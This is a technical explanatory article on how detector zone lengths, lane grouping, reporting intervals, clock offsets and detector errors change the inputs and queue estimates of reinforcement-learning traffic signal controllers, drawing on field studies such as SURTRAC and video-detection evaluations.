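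An engineer who keeps the old actuated program as a backup therefore cannot freely resize its zones to suit a learned controller, because that would change the backup's timing. With radar or video, the engineer may be able to draw a second set of zones for the learned controller, but with loops, it usually has to use the ones already in the pavement.

### A queue longer than the zone

Now suppose that 15 cars are waiting in one lane, with their front bumpers 7.5 metres apart and the first one at the stop bar. This is close to the handbook's allowance of 7.6 metres per queued vehicle. The queue is about 110 metres long. A zone that starts at the stop bar can hold only part of it:

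| Zone length | Cars wholly inside | Cars at least partly inside | Cars entirely outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 20 m | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 50 m | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 100 m | 13 | 14 | 1 |

The programmer has to decide whether to count a car that straddles the zone's edge, and the two middle columns show the result of each choice. In the 10-metre zone, counting the car doubles the reading.

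For a detector that counts cars, the reading is the smaller of two numbers, the true queue and the number of cars that fit:

reading = min(n, N_L)

With a 50-metre zone, N_L is 7 whether the queue has 7, 15 or 30 cars. Multiplying by 15/7 would correct the reading for the queue of 15, but it would also turn a real queue of 7 into 15. The zone doesn't count the cars outside it, so f cannot distinguish these queues.

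Whether this matters depends on the decision. If 15 cars are waiting on one street and none on the other, a reading of 7 is enough to choose the right street. If 8 cars are waiting on the side street and 30 on the main road, both readings are 7, and they would still be 7 if the queues were swapped. The best action may well differ between those two cases, but the agent gets the same numbers. This problem, called aliasing, occurs at the busiest times, when a wrong choice delays the most people. Al Rafi and colleagues applied the same four zone lengths to trained policies and found that the restricted zones did more harm, at the median, than noisy or failed sensors.

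Many real detectors give less information than the table suggests because they do not count the vehicles in the zone. A long loop produces the same "on" signal for one car as for three, so the Federal Highway Administration's handbook advises against using long loops to detect long queues. The 1,817 intersections in the Florida data had only stop-bar and upstream detectors, and none had the dedicated count detectors that the most advanced layouts include.

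The best length for a detection zone depends on its purpose. If the zone only outputs on or off, a 2-metre zone at the stop bar can separate successive moving cars, while a 50-metre zone may merge them into one long actuation. A long zone avoids this problem if it reports the number and position of the vehicles inside it, which requires radar, video or a similar sensor.

### Detectors set back from the stop bar

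A small detector well upstream registers cars as they arrive but normally not those already waiting. About 15 queued cars fit between the stop bar and a loop 120 metres upstream, so the loop's current reading can be the same with 2 cars waiting as with 12. If the queue reaches the loop, the loop's signal stays on, and the agent can learn that the queue is at least 120 metres long but not how much longer.

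Distance also changes how much warning the agent gets. At 50 km/h, a car crosses a detector 120 metres away almost 9 seconds before it could reach the stop bar, but enters a 45-metre zone only about 3 seconds before. An entry called "approaching vehicles" would therefore refer to different moments in a car's approach in the two configurations, even if each detector were perfect. Subtracting the difference in travel time works for a car that keeps its speed, but not for one that brakes to join a queue.

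The intersection north of Indianapolis studied in *Graphical Performance Measures for Practitioners to Triage Split Failure Trouble Calls* (Freije, Hainen and colleagues, 2014) had stop-bar detectors for the side-street and left-turn phases, but the main road's through phases had only detectors 405 feet (123 m) upstream. The researchers could not sensibly apply their occupancy measure to the through phases, so they used the ratio of traffic volume to capacity instead. An agent at such an intersection would have to compare streets using different kinds of measurements. It could learn to do so if the simulator had the same detector layout, but a policy trained with a queue reading for every lane could not use these inputs directly.

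### Several lanes on one channel

Loops in adjacent lanes often share a cable and therefore a channel, which is a single input to the signal controller. That input is on whenever either lane is occupied. The handbook warns that this can cause errors in the reported vehicle count. For example, two cars that cross side by side produce one actuation.

The effect on occupancy is easy to calculate if the lanes are independent. If each lane is occupied a fraction p of the time, the shared channel is on for

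1 − (1 − p)²

With p at 20%, a detector shared by two lanes reads 36%, and with p at 60%, it reads 84%. A detector shared by three lanes at 50% each would read 87.5%. If the lanes are known to carry equal traffic, f can reverse the formula to recover p, but it cannot do so in general. A shared reading of 84% could also come from one lane at 84% and an empty one, which might call for a different phase if one lane is for turning.

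Grouping detectors along the lane also causes problems. Sunkari and colleagues simulated high-speed approaches under actuated control with the stop-bar and upstream detectors on the same channel. Delays rose, more vehicles were caught by the yellow where drivers find it hard to decide whether to stop, and more greens ran to their maximum length. On a shared channel, a car waiting at the stop bar produces the same signal as a car approaching at speed, although the two need different treatment.

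### The effect on measured split failures

Zone length and lane grouping also affect the measurements that engineers use to judge a signal. A split failure is a green too short to clear the queue. Freije and colleagues identify a probable split failure when the stop-bar detector is occupied for at least 80% of the green and at least 80% of the first five seconds of red, and the controller ended the green because its time ran out.

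Freije and colleagues acknowledge that the green measure is "quite sensitive to detector length". The occupancy formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the queue has cleared and cars are passing during the green at 10 metres per second, one every 3 seconds. A 2-metre zone is then occupied 22% of the time and a 20-metre zone 82%. The light turns red with one more car 25 metres from the stop bar, which we assume for simplicity approaches at a steady 6 metres per second. It enters the 20-metre zone after 0.8 seconds and occupies it for 83% of the five-second window. It reaches the 2-metre zone much later and occupies it for only 23% of the window.

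With the longer zone, both readings pass the 80% threshold, so the result looks like a split failure even though nobody waited through a green. Checking how the green ended may not help. Cars 3 seconds apart leave the 20-metre zone empty for only about half a second at a time, so a passage time of one second would keep extending the green until its limit.

Combining detectors on one channel also raises the measured occupancy. Freije and colleagues treated two lanes of one approach as occupied if either of them was. In the cycle they illustrate, the combined detector was on for the entire green and for 90% of the first five seconds of red. That reading was correct, since photographs confirmed that a waiting car had failed to get through. But two lanes that are each occupied 60% of the time would also exceed the threshold when combined, even though neither would exceed it alone.

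*Improvements to methodologies for signalized intersection capacity analysis and performance measurement* (Emtenan, 2022) examines how the accuracy of split-failure measures depends on the length of the stop-bar zone and on whether detectors are assigned to single lanes or to a whole approach. It also examines how the distance of upstream detectors affects measures of progression, which is how well a green coincides with the arrival of traffic from the previous signal. Emtenan describes detector-based performance measures in general as sensitive to configuration.

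Such measures can still be useful at a single junction. In Indiana, engineers moved 4% of the split time from each of the two main-road phases to a side-street phase. Between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., oversaturated cycles on the minor movements fell from 304 on one Thursday to 222 on the next. The detectors did not change, so any bias they had was present on both days. Counts from two junctions with different detection zones would be hard to compare. An agency that ranks its junctions by split failures to decide where to install a learned controller could be ranking them partly by zone length.

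*Comparison at Scale of Traffic Signal Cycle Split Failure Identification* (Saldivar-Carranza, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) compared the occupancy method with a newer one based on the recorded paths of connected vehicles. These paths do not depend on where the agency has drawn its detection zones, but they exist only for vehicles that transmit their position.

### The zones inside simulators

A simulator can supply the position of every car, so the programmer chooses any limit on what the agent receives. Several research projects use 50 metres. *PyTSC* (2024), a software platform for training signal controllers, gives each signal a 50-metre range, which it describes as equivalent to what common practical sensors provide. *Unicorn* (2025) measures queues over 50 metres on both the incoming and outgoing lanes. *CROSS* (2026) bases its reward on queues within 50 metres of the intersection.

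*Unicorn* and *CROSS* both describe their detectors as induction loops. A real loop of that length would be about twice as long as the handbook's usual maximum, and it would detect only that something was above it. The simulated detector measures queue length, which is closer to what a camera or radar unit does. If a city relied on the description and connected the agent to its existing loops, the agent would receive a presence signal instead of a queue length.

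Other state designs have no such limit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* uses the number of vehicles in each approach lane, assuming that connected vehicles or video can provide it. For the queue of 15, this state would contain 15 if the lane was long enough, and a 50-metre design would contain 7, though both values might be called "vehicle count".

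LemgoRL's virtual detectors follow the geometry of a particular junction. With cars 7.5 metres apart, the 45-metre zones hold six whole cars per lane, and the 30-metre zones on the southern approach hold four. Müller and colleagues argue that the shorter zone does not distort the state or the reward, because so little traffic comes from the south that the detector can still track all of it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the traffic volume and would fail if a diversion sent more cars that way. It also does not cover the other three approaches, where a queue of seven or more cars in a lane extends past the zone, and the junction is known for congestion.

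These lengths limit the values that the policy encounters in training. If LemgoRL's scaling constant of 30 is a divisor in metres, a full 45-metre zone gives a queue entry of 1.5, the highest value in training. If an installer then fits a sensor that covers 100 metres, a long queue could produce an entry of 3.3. This is far outside the training range, and a simple range check would catch it. If the installed zone covers only 20 metres, the entry can never exceed 0.67. Every value is then well within the training range, but a full zone looks like a queue of moderate length. An installer is therefore less likely to notice a zone that is too short than one that is too long. The short zone also loses information, while the long zone can be corrected by having f ignore everything beyond 45 metres.

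Deng and colleagues propose a way to accommodate sensors of any range. They observe that existing ways of dividing the road into cells ignore the detection range, so the inputs of a trained model may not match what the sensors at a site can supply. Their method always uses the same number of cells, with short ones near the stop bar and longer ones farther away. Cell number k has the length

a · ln(k + 1) + b · k

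and a and b are chosen so that the first cell has a set length and all the cells together add up to the sensor's range. For a 500-metre range, ten cells and a first cell of 7 metres, the last cell is about 95 metres long. In their simulations, variable cells gave better control than cells of equal length.

The method guarantees that the list has the right number of entries, which Deng and colleagues say allows direct transfer to other intersections, but the meaning of each entry still depends on the sensor's range. Applying their formula to a 150-metre sensor gives a tenth cell that runs from about 132 to 150 metres. With the 500-metre sensor, the tenth cell runs from about 405 to 500 metres. Four cars in the first cell would be a dense group about to arrive, while four cars in the second would be light traffic half a minute away at 50 km/h. Of the three quantities the method records for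 each cell, the number of vehicles grows automatically with the cell's length, while average speed and the share of the road covered by vehicles do not. None of the three includes the distance to the stop bar, so a policy that had learned how soon the cars in cell ten would arrive would have to learn it again for the new sensor.

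## Reporting intervals: how timing changes the state

Two detectors with identical zones can still give an agent different numbers, because each number also depends on how often the equipment checks the detector, how long a period the number covers, how often messages go out, and how late they arrive. People often use "frequency" for all of these, though an engineer can usually change one without changing the others.

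### Sampling, averaging, reporting and delay

The sampling interval is the time between successive checks of a detector's on/off signal. In the Joint Committee on the NTCIP's *NTCIP 1202 Version 04* (2025), a draft of the US data standard for signal controllers, the controller's processing cycle is a tenth of a second, so the controller's log can time an event to about that precision. The averaging period is the time that one reading covers, such as the minute in "cars per minute". The reporting interval is the time between messages, and it can differ from both the sampling interval and the averaging period. The delay is the time from the end of the averaging period until the agent can use the reading.

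An occupancy reading that reaches the agent at time t is then

r(t) = (1/W) ∫ o(u) du, with u running from t − d − W to t − d

where o(u) is 1 while a vehicle is in the zone and 0 otherwise, W is the averaging period and d is the delay. Sampling replaces the integral with a sum over separate checks. Until the next report arrives, the agent goes on using r(t) while the data behind it get older.

Sampling rate is easy to confuse with reporting rate. The car in the earlier occupancy example kept a 2-metre zone occupied for 0.65 seconds. A computer that checks the zone once a second and reports each reading will miss such a car about 35% of the time. A controller that also reports once a second, but checks ten times a second and sends the total number of cars, should miss none. The first system still gets occupancy right on average, because a zone that is occupied 5% of the time also reads "on"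 in about 5% of the checks. An installer who compared only occupancies would therefore not find the missing cars.

Averaging and reporting differ too, since one message a minute can carry a single total or a complete history of that minute.

### What field equipment reports

The Federal Highway Administration built an adaptive control system around the second kind of message. *ACS-Lite Algorithmic Architecture* (Luyanda, Gettman and colleagues, 2003) describes software for existing "closed-loop" systems, the common three-level kind with field masters. The aim was to spare agencies the upgrade and maintenance costs of systems that optimise signals every second. Communication lines were a large part of the problem. According to *ACS Lite Project Overview* (Ghaman, Gettman and Shelby, 2004), about half of closed-loop systems ran at 1,200 baud and half at 9,600. USDOT's training guide, *Specifying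 Requirements for Actuated Traffic Signal Controllers*, adds that up to eight controllers often shared one 1,200-bit-per-second line. With eight on the line, each controller gets 150 bits a second, or fewer than 20 bytes, before overhead.

ACS Lite works within these limits by polling each controller once a minute for a list of time-stamped state changes. According to National Academies Press' *ACS Lite*, a collection of vendors' descriptions from about 2009, the controller keeps each report until the end of the following minute, so the system can request it again if a poll fails. A system that polls every second usually loses the data for good when it misses a poll. But with ACS Lite, an event can be a minute old when it arrives, or nearly two if the first polls fail.

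ACS Lite can use old data because it only adjusts the timing plan, at most every 5 to 10 minutes, and leaves second-by-second decisions to the ordinary actuated logic. An agent like the one in Lemgo, which chooses a phase every second, could not run on the same feed. The log would still be very useful for working out afterwards what the agent's state should have been.

Other systems combine the intervals differently:

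| System | Detector data | How often control uses them |
|---|---|---|
| ACS Lite | Time-stamped changes, sent once a minute | Every 5 to 10 minutes at most |
| Los Angeles ATCS | Volume and occupancy, collected every second | Once a cycle |
| BALANCE (Germany), network level | Raw data, or totals over no more than 2 minutes | Every 5 minutes |
| InSync | Camera estimates of queue and occupancy, updated every second | Continually |

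Equipment has improved since then. According to USDOT, about 65% of the 307,000 signal controllers in service in the United States in 2011 were older types without built-in network ports. In Minnesota in 2019, such controllers made up only about 5%. But a faster connection does not determine what data an agency collects. The National Academies report that North Carolina has about 1,000 signals able to produce high-resolution data, and that the state is still deciding how to use them in daily operations. Faster polling also risks overloading controllers. USDOT knows of networked controllers that could not handle the volume of messages.

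NTCIP 1202 allows a central computer to poll a controller or to rely on exception reports, which the controller sends when a chosen condition changes. In a USDOT example of a signal with a 120-second cycle, reporting the phases every second takes 120 messages per cycle, while reporting each change to green takes about six. But unless the agency specifies otherwise, the 2025 draft allows a controller 10 seconds to begin sending an exception report, compared with 25 milliseconds to begin answering a poll. An agent could therefore learn of a green 10 seconds late even when the equipment meets the standard. A lack of reports can also mean either that nothing has changed or that the link has failed.

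According to the Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Notice of Intent to Adopt* (2025), the joint committee approved version 4 as a recommended standard in July 2025, but formal adoption was still to follow. The draft has separate entries for the period, sample time and sample duration of volume and occupancy data. An installer should read these from each controller, because a count of 12 vehicles means little without them.

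### Six decisions from one report

If reports arrive every 60 seconds and the agent decides every 10 seconds, it makes six decisions from each report. If the report is an average over the previous minute and arrives without delay, the middle of that minute is 30 seconds old at the first decision and 80 seconds old at the sixth.

Even a snapshot goes out of date quickly. Suppose an agent makes a decision every 10 seconds but gets a report only every 60 seconds. A report shows ten cars on the side street and none on the main road, so the agent gives the side street a green. The cars leave 2.5 seconds apart, so the street is empty after 25 seconds if nobody else arrives. The decisions at 0, 10 and 20 seconds are reasonable, but at 30, 40 and 50 seconds the agent's state still shows ten cars, and it keeps the green on an empty street. Meanwhile, one car arrives on the main road every 5 seconds,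 so 12 are waiting when the next report comes in. The signal therefore tends to change when a report arrives rather than when a queue clears.

The agent may have enough information to avoid part of this error. If its state includes the time elapsed in the current phase, it could infer from "ten cars, green for 30 seconds" that the ten have gone. A policy trained on one-minute reports can learn this, but one trained on fresh readings has learned to treat the ten cars as still there, because the count in its simulator was always current. Neither policy can detect the cars arriving on the main road until the next report, though the one trained on one-minute reports can learn how many to expect.

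The acceptable age of sensor data depends on the decision the controller makes. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control*, trained a policy on vehicle counts for each lane in 5-minute intervals, with no shorter-term data in the state. Their agent sets the cycle length and each phase's share of the green, which engineers often leave unchanged for hours, rather than choosing the next phase. Five-minute totals suit that task, but they cannot help the agent respond to a single group of cars. They also yield only about 8,600 samples per month at one intersection. The records do not include queues or delays, so Li and colleagues had to infer the reward from traffic flow theory. In a simulation built to match data from a real Chinese intersection, their method did better than the alternatives they tried.

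### Steady traffic, fluctuating counts

Averaging causes a different problem when the averaging period does not match the signal's cycle. Take a street with a 90-second cycle and a green in the first 30 seconds of each cycle. Cars arrive evenly at 400 an hour, or ten per cycle, and every green clears all of them. A detector at the stop bar reports its count once a minute:

| Period covered | Seconds of green | Cars counted |
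|---|---|---|
| 0–60 s | 30 | 10 |
| 60–120 s | 30 | 10 |
| 120–180 s | 0 | 0 |

Converted to hourly rates, the reports repeat the sequence 600, 600, 0, even though demand is constant and the detector makes no errors. A detector far enough upstream would count six or seven cars every minute, unless another signal was releasing the traffic in bunches.

A stop-bar count measures how many cars the signal served, which matches demand only over a long enough period. If a learned controller has learned that a count of zero means an empty street, it may leave the street on red, and the count then stays at zero while the queue grows. A separate presence signal from the stop bar would break this loop, as would a maximum red time.

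Averaging the last two reports gives 10, 5 and 5, which is better but still uneven. Averaging three gives a steady 6.7 cars a minute, because 180 seconds is the shortest time that contains a whole number of both reports and cycles. But that average includes data from up to three minutes ago, and it works only for this cycle length. An 80-second cycle would need four reports, and a learned controller that picks phases freely has no fixed cycle to match.

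If the controller also records when the light was green, f can divide each count by the seconds of green. The first two reports then both give one car for every 3 seconds of green. The third gives zero divided by zero, and f should treat it as missing, because a detector that counts only departures can't measure demand during a full minute of red. The older adaptive systems avoid this problem in similar ways. ACS Lite relies mainly on detector data from the green intervals, and the Los Angeles system adjusts its timings cycle by cycle.

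### Keeping recent history in the state

An agent can also receive a series of past readings instead of only the latest one. Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) did this for a junction in Greater Manchester in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*. Their agent receives the occupancy of each lane's detection area and the current phase for the last 12 seconds, in steps of 0.6 seconds, so each quantity has 20 entries. Once the minimum green has passed, the agent can extend the phase by 0.6 seconds at a time. The past readings let a network distinguish a growing queue from a shrinking one even if the latest occupancy is the same, but 12 seconds is too short to cover a typical red.

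Suppose the sensor on the street reports only every 6 seconds. If a programmer fills the buffer by repeating each report until the next one arrives, the 20 entries contain about two distinct values, and a steadily growing queue appears to stand still and then jump. If the programmer instead adds one entry per report, the 20 entries cover 120 seconds rather than 12, and a queue that took a minute to form appears to have formed in 6 seconds. In both cases, the list has the right length and every value is a genuine reading.

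Wang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Using High-Resolution Event-Based Data*, start from the times each detector switches on and off. They argue that averages of occupancy and speed lose much of the information a signal controller needs. For example, a one-minute occupancy of 50% could come from one car that stood on the detector for 30 seconds or from 15 cars that each took 2 seconds to cross it. Their method divides the last 60 seconds into one-second steps. For each step, it records whether a vehicle arrived at the detector, how much of the step the detector was occupied, and how much of the step the lane had a green light. The step must be no longer than the shortest time between two vehicles, so that no step contains two arrivals.

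For an intersection with 12 approach lanes, this produces 4,320 numbers. In simulation, the agent clearly outperformed a fixed-time controller and an actuated controller. Those comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from the finer data, because neither baseline was the same agent using averaged data.

### Which losses the computation can repair

Turning fine data into coarse data is straightforward. If a policy was trained on one-minute counts and the street sensors supply an event log, f can add up the events in each minute and match the training definition exactly. If the sensors supply readings more often than the simulator did, f can skip some of them.

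Ten-second counts cannot be recovered from a one-minute count alone. Given a count of 12 cars in a minute, f could report two cars in each 10-second step, which would preserve the total, but all 12 might have arrived in the last 10 seconds. A second source, such as a log showing when the upstream signal turned green, can sometimes distinguish the two cases. The same limit applies to a car that crossed the zone between two checks, and to a message that never arrived and that no device stored.

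A known, constant delay is somewhere in between. If the agent receives a complete description of the road as it was 5 seconds ago, that description and a record of the agent's own actions since then contain everything available for predicting the present. Including those actions in the state lets a policy learn to compensate for the delay as far as possible. It can allow for cars that the recent green has released and cars that an upstream detector registered before they reached the junction, but not for a particular car that no detector had registered 5 seconds ago. If the only detector is at the stop bar, that includes every car still on its way.

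Training with the delay also makes the mapping consistent. Chen and colleagues describe a design for several intersections in which controllers exchange information from the previous time step, so that late messages do less harm. This approach works only if the delay stays close to the one in training. The delay often varies over weak wireless links, and the agent cannot tell a fresh reading from an old one unless the reading carries a time stamp. With time stamps, f can hold every reading until it reaches a fixed age, which makes some readings older than necessary but keeps their meaning constant. It can also pass each reading's age to the policy as another entry, provided the policy was trained with it.

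The software also needs a rule for filling gaps in the data. Replacing a missing count with zero makes the street look empty, while repeating the last value makes it look unchanged. The simulator should apply the same rule as the field software. At some point the data become too old for any rule to work, and conventional products already limit how long they wait for new data. InSync, for instance, places a call on every phase if its interface board receives nothing from the processor for 2 seconds. This is safe for an actuated controller, but a learned policy that received the same calls as part of x would treat them as traffic on every street.

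### Clocks that disagree

Time stamps help only if the devices agree on the time. USDOT compares the clocks that signal controllers use. Some count the cycles of the mains electricity supply, which can drift by as much as a second in a minute over short periods and by a minute or more in a day. Quartz clocks are accurate over short periods but need resetting about once a day to stay within a couple of seconds of neighbouring signals. Satellite receivers do not drift. A central computer can also send out the time, though the message may take a few seconds to arrive.

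This is usually good enough for conventional control, because coordinated signals need to agree only within a few seconds and a change of timing plan can be off by minutes. The clocks of two controllers on the same power circuit also drift together, so the controllers stay coordinated even when both clocks are wrong. A camera computer with satellite time would not drift with them. As Chen and colleagues note, field masters synchronise the clocks of local controllers, but equipment that a team adds for a learned controller may not be included.

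Suppose the camera's clock is 3 seconds behind the controller's. The first car in a queue starts to move 2 seconds after the light turns green, but the camera stamps that movement 1 second before the green. When f matches the two records by their time stamps, x shows cars starting to move on red. In a buffer with steps of 0.6 seconds, the vehicle data are offset by five entries from the signal data. A policy that relies on how a queue responds to a green would receive sequences that never occurred in training.

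Clock errors also shift when each averaging period starts and ends. In the example with one-minute counts, moving the reporting periods 15 seconds later splits some green phases between two reports. If cars leave 2.5 seconds apart until the queue clears, the counts change from 10, 10 and 0 to about 4, 10 and 6, even though the traffic and signal timing are the same.

A constant offset is easy to correct once measured, because f can add 3 seconds to every camera time stamp. The traffic provides a rough measurement, since the time between a recorded green and the first departure from a standing queue should stay about the same from day to day. A drifting clock needs repeated correction, and a daily reset can introduce a jump. If the reset moves the clock back by 2 seconds, the log covers the same two seconds twice, and software that sorts by time will mix events from before and after the reset.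 A separate counter that only increases would preserve the order of events on that device, but it would not show how they line up with events on another device.

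## Computing queue length from imperfect detectors

Queue length is the most common element of a learned controller's state, but most detectors only register that something is in their zone. So the function f has to estimate the queue, usually by counting vehicles in and out, interpreting occupancy, or tracking vehicles individually. Detector errors affect each method differently.

### Counting cars in and out

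The simplest method uses an advance detector upstream and another at the stop bar. In each time step, f adds the cars that crossed the first and subtracts the cars that crossed the second:

q(t+1) = q(t) + in − out

If the estimate is 4 and three cars cross the advance detector while one leaves the queue, the new estimate is 6. This number includes cars still driving towards the queue. *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2013) describes how SURTRAC handles this. SURTRAC assumes every car travels from the advance detector at a constant speed, and adds the car to the queue only once it should have reached it.

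Each estimate starts from the previous one, so errors accumulate. Suppose 600 cars pass through in an hour, and the advance detector misses 12 more of them (2%) than the stop-bar detector does. The formula then subtracts 12 more cars than it adds, so the estimate ends up 12 cars too low. If the stop-bar detector misses 12 more instead, the estimate is 12 too high. Even when both detectors have the same average error, their counts can differ by chance. If each detector independently has a 2% chance of missing each car, the counts typically differ by about 5 after an hour.

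Vehicle counts that are accurate enough for a traffic survey can be far too inaccurate for computing queue length. *Integrating Intersection Traffic Signal Data into a Traffic Monitoring Program*, a 2014 evaluation for Georgia's transportation department, found that 15-minute counts were more than 90% accurate at most of its sites. At 600 cars an hour, a 10% error in a 15-minute count is 15 cars. Some sites overcounted because their detection zones were so close to the stop bar that vehicles queued on top of them.

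Even perfect detectors would not solve the problem if cars can enter or leave the road between them. In Pittsburgh, where SURTRAC runs, Xie and colleagues found that the ratio of counted arrivals to counted departures varied greatly over a single day. They attribute this to side streets and on-street parking as well as detection errors.

### Resetting the estimate

The usual remedy is to set q to zero whenever the queue is known to be empty. With a 90-second cycle, 600 cars an hour is 15 per cycle, so a 2% difference adds an error of only 0.3 cars before the next reset. Resets help least in heavy congestion, because if the queue fails to clear for half an hour, the error grows to 6 cars.

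SURTRAC infers that the queue is empty when the approach has a green light and its stop-bar detectors have been almost completely unoccupied for about 4 seconds. It sets the queue to the full capacity of the road if the advance and stop-bar detectors have both been almost continuously occupied for about 6 seconds while the approach has no green light. Xie and colleagues consider this second adjustment especially important for cameras, which have trouble finding the gaps between vehicles in dense traffic.

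SURTRAC also keeps the estimate from falling below zero. This corrects an estimate that is too low, but only if the real queue empties. If five cars are left at the end of every green, the estimate can drift down until it is zero when the green ends, and then stay five cars too low.

In *Queue-Length Estimation Using Real-Time Traffic Data*, Amini, Pedarsani and colleagues use each reset to learn the detectors' bias. When the queue empties, any cars left in the estimate must be an error. If 50 seconds of counting leaves one car too many, the apparent bias is 0.02 cars per second. The algorithm moves its correction part of the way towards that value and subtracts it continuously during the next queue. In a simulation where the advance detector registered 95% of cars and the stop-bar detector 85%, the correction came close to the true bias after about 30 queues.

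Amini and colleagues proved that the correction converges if the bias is constant and the stop-bar detector reliably shows when the queue is empty. Their field data, from an intersection in Beaufort, USA, did not fully meet the second condition. No detector there measured emptiness directly, so they declared the queue empty if nobody crossed the stop bar for more than 3 seconds of green. A slow driver in the middle of a queue could therefore cause it to be declared empty by mistake. On one approach, they identified 351 separate queues in 354 signal cycles with this rule, so resets were frequent, but they had no ground truth to check the estimates against.

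### Occupancy and tracking

Occupancy can show where a queue ended. Suppose a queue extends past the loop in the earlier example, 120 metres upstream, with 15 cars waiting between the loop and the stop bar. After the light turns green, the cars start moving one after another, and those queued behind the loop cross it close together. Once the last of them has passed, the gaps between cars widen. If eight cars crossed before the gaps widened, the queue had reached about 23 cars.

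This method counts cars beyond the advance detector, which the in-and-out formula cannot do, but its estimate arrives late. If each car starts 1.25 seconds after the one in front, the sixteenth starts about 19 seconds into the green. Eight cars crossing 2 seconds apart take another 16 seconds, so the estimate is complete after about 35 seconds. This is soon enough to evaluate the signal or plan the next cycle, but too late for an agent that had to choose a phase half a minute earlier.

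Tracking comes closest to measuring the queue directly. Software locates each vehicle in a camera image or radar return, matches it to the same vehicle a moment earlier, calculates its speed, and counts the slow vehicles in each lane. Because the software can recount the queue each time, a car missed in one frame need not affect later estimates. Its errors depend more on where the vehicles are. A truck can hide the cars behind it for an entire red light, and Sunkari and colleagues note that video detection becomes less accurate with distance. In their study, signals with continuously tracking radar performed better than signals with loops, but the comparison did not cover queue estimates.

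According to Amini and colleagues, most algorithms for estimating queues have been tested only in simulation. They cite one exception, a study that checked four methods for freeway ramps against video recordings of real queues.

### Four kinds of detector error

*Evaluation of Video Detection Systems, Volume 1* (Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi, 2008) sorts detector errors into four types. A "call" here means an actuation.

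- A missed call means that the detector does not register a vehicle that is there.
- A false call means that it registers a vehicle when none is there.
- A stuck-on call continues after the vehicle has left.
- A dropped call ends while the vehicle is still there.

The same error can push a counted queue in either direction, depending on which detector makes it:

| Error | At the advance detector | At the stop bar |
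|---|---|---|
| Missed call | Queue too low | Queue too high |
| False call | Queue too high | Queue too low |
| Stuck-on call | Hides later arrivals, so queue too low | Hides later departures and blocks the reset, so queue too high |
| Dropped call | May count one car twice, so queue too high | May count one car twice or trigger a false reset, so queue too low |

A detector or its data link can also fail altogether. On a typical day in 2005, only 60% of California's freeway sensor network of about 25,000 loops provided reliable measurements. Freeway loops have different maintenance and communications from loops at intersections, so the rate at intersections may differ. If a stop-bar detector stops reporting and f treats the missing data as zeros, the counting formula adds every arrival and subtracts no departures. With 600 cars arriving an hour, the estimate rises by 10 cars a minute until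 it reaches whatever cap the programmer has set.

### Three camera systems on one approach

Medina and colleagues compared three commercial video systems, Autoscope, Iteris and Peek, at an intersection in Rantoul, Illinois. The cameras were mounted side by side above an approach with two left-turn lanes and one lane for through and right-turning traffic. Each system had a detection zone in every lane at the stop bar and another about 250 feet (76 m) upstream. A program used data from loops in the pavement to find possible errors, and a researcher checked each one on video.

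The vendors set up their own systems in August 2005. After about seven weeks of data collection, they received the results and could make changes. The table shows the error rates after those changes for all three lanes combined, in ten hours of daytime and ten hours of night-time data. It gives false calls as a percentage of the video system's calls and missed calls as a percentage of the loops' calls.

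| Zones and time | Autoscope: false / missed | Iteris: false / missed | Peek: false / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop bar, day | 2.2% / 0.4% | 8.9% / 0.1% | 7.1% / 1.1% |
| Stop bar, night | 29.5% / 0% | 6.2% / 0% | 8.5% / 7.3% |
| Advance, day | 2.3% / 3.8% | 10.9% / 2.4% | 6.1% / 14.3% |
| Advance, night | 25.8% / 0.1% | 5.3% / 0.1% | 3.3% / 1.9% |

These products are two decades old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current equipment. The patterns are more useful. Peek's daytime rates differ by 13.2 percentage points between the advance and stop-bar zones, far more than the 2% difference in the earlier example. At 600 cars an hour, missed cars alone would lower a counted queue by 79 cars an hour if nothing reset it.

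Reducing one kind of error often increased another. At night, Peek's software relied mainly on headlights and dropped 11.4% of calls at the stop bar because stopped cars' headlights shone past the zone. The vendor eliminated the dropped calls by extending the zones beyond the stop bar, but false calls rose from 2% to 8.5% and missed calls from 1% to 7.3%. In the daytime advance zones, missed calls fell from 37.5% to 14.3%, while false calls rose from 1% to 6.1%.

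Autoscope's changes avoided this trade-off in its daytime advance zones, reducing both missed and false calls. In Iteris's advance zones, night-time false calls fell from 10.8% to 5.3% even though the zones had not been changed. Medina and colleagues suggest that slightly different traffic may explain this. Similarly small changes in the other systems are therefore weak evidence that an adjustment worked.

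An error rate combined across lanes can hide large differences between them. Peek missed 7.3% of calls at night overall, but it missed 19.1% of vehicles in the through and right-turn lane and none in the left-turn lanes. A controller using those readings would underestimate the queue only in the through and right-turn lane.

An error that is harmless for an actuated signal may not be harmless for a learned one. Most false calls in the outer left-turn lane came from vehicles in the adjacent left-turn lane. Medina and colleagues reasoned that these calls would have practically no effect on the signal because both lanes request the same phase. But if x has a separate queue entry for each lane, one car may appear in both.

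The definitions also suit conventional control. Medina and colleagues counted a call as stuck-on only if it lasted more than 10 seconds longer than the loop's signal, and as dropped only if it ended more than 5 seconds early. A detector that held every call 9 seconds too long would have no stuck-on calls, but it would give an agent that reads its state every second nine wrong readings per car.

### SURTRAC's correction

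SURTRAC plans its green lights by predicting when groups of vehicles will reach the intersection and how long each will take to pass. It started running at nine intersections in Pittsburgh in June 2012. Soon afterwards, an evaluation found that travel times had fallen by 25% and waiting times by 40% compared with the previous signal plans. Xie and colleagues then added corrections for problems they had observed in operation.

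One correction deals with cars that the advance detectors miss. The software compares the average flow at the two sets of detectors, updated every five minutes:

ratio = arrivals counted / departures counted

If the ratio of advance-detector counts to stop-bar counts is below 1, the correction divides each new arrival count by that ratio. For example, if the advance detectors counted 45 cars and the stop-bar detectors 50, the ratio is 0.9, and each newly detected car counts as 1.11 cars. In simulations with rush-hour traffic, Xie and colleagues removed up to half of the advance detectors' counts. Performance dropped considerably without the correction but stayed close to the best level with it.

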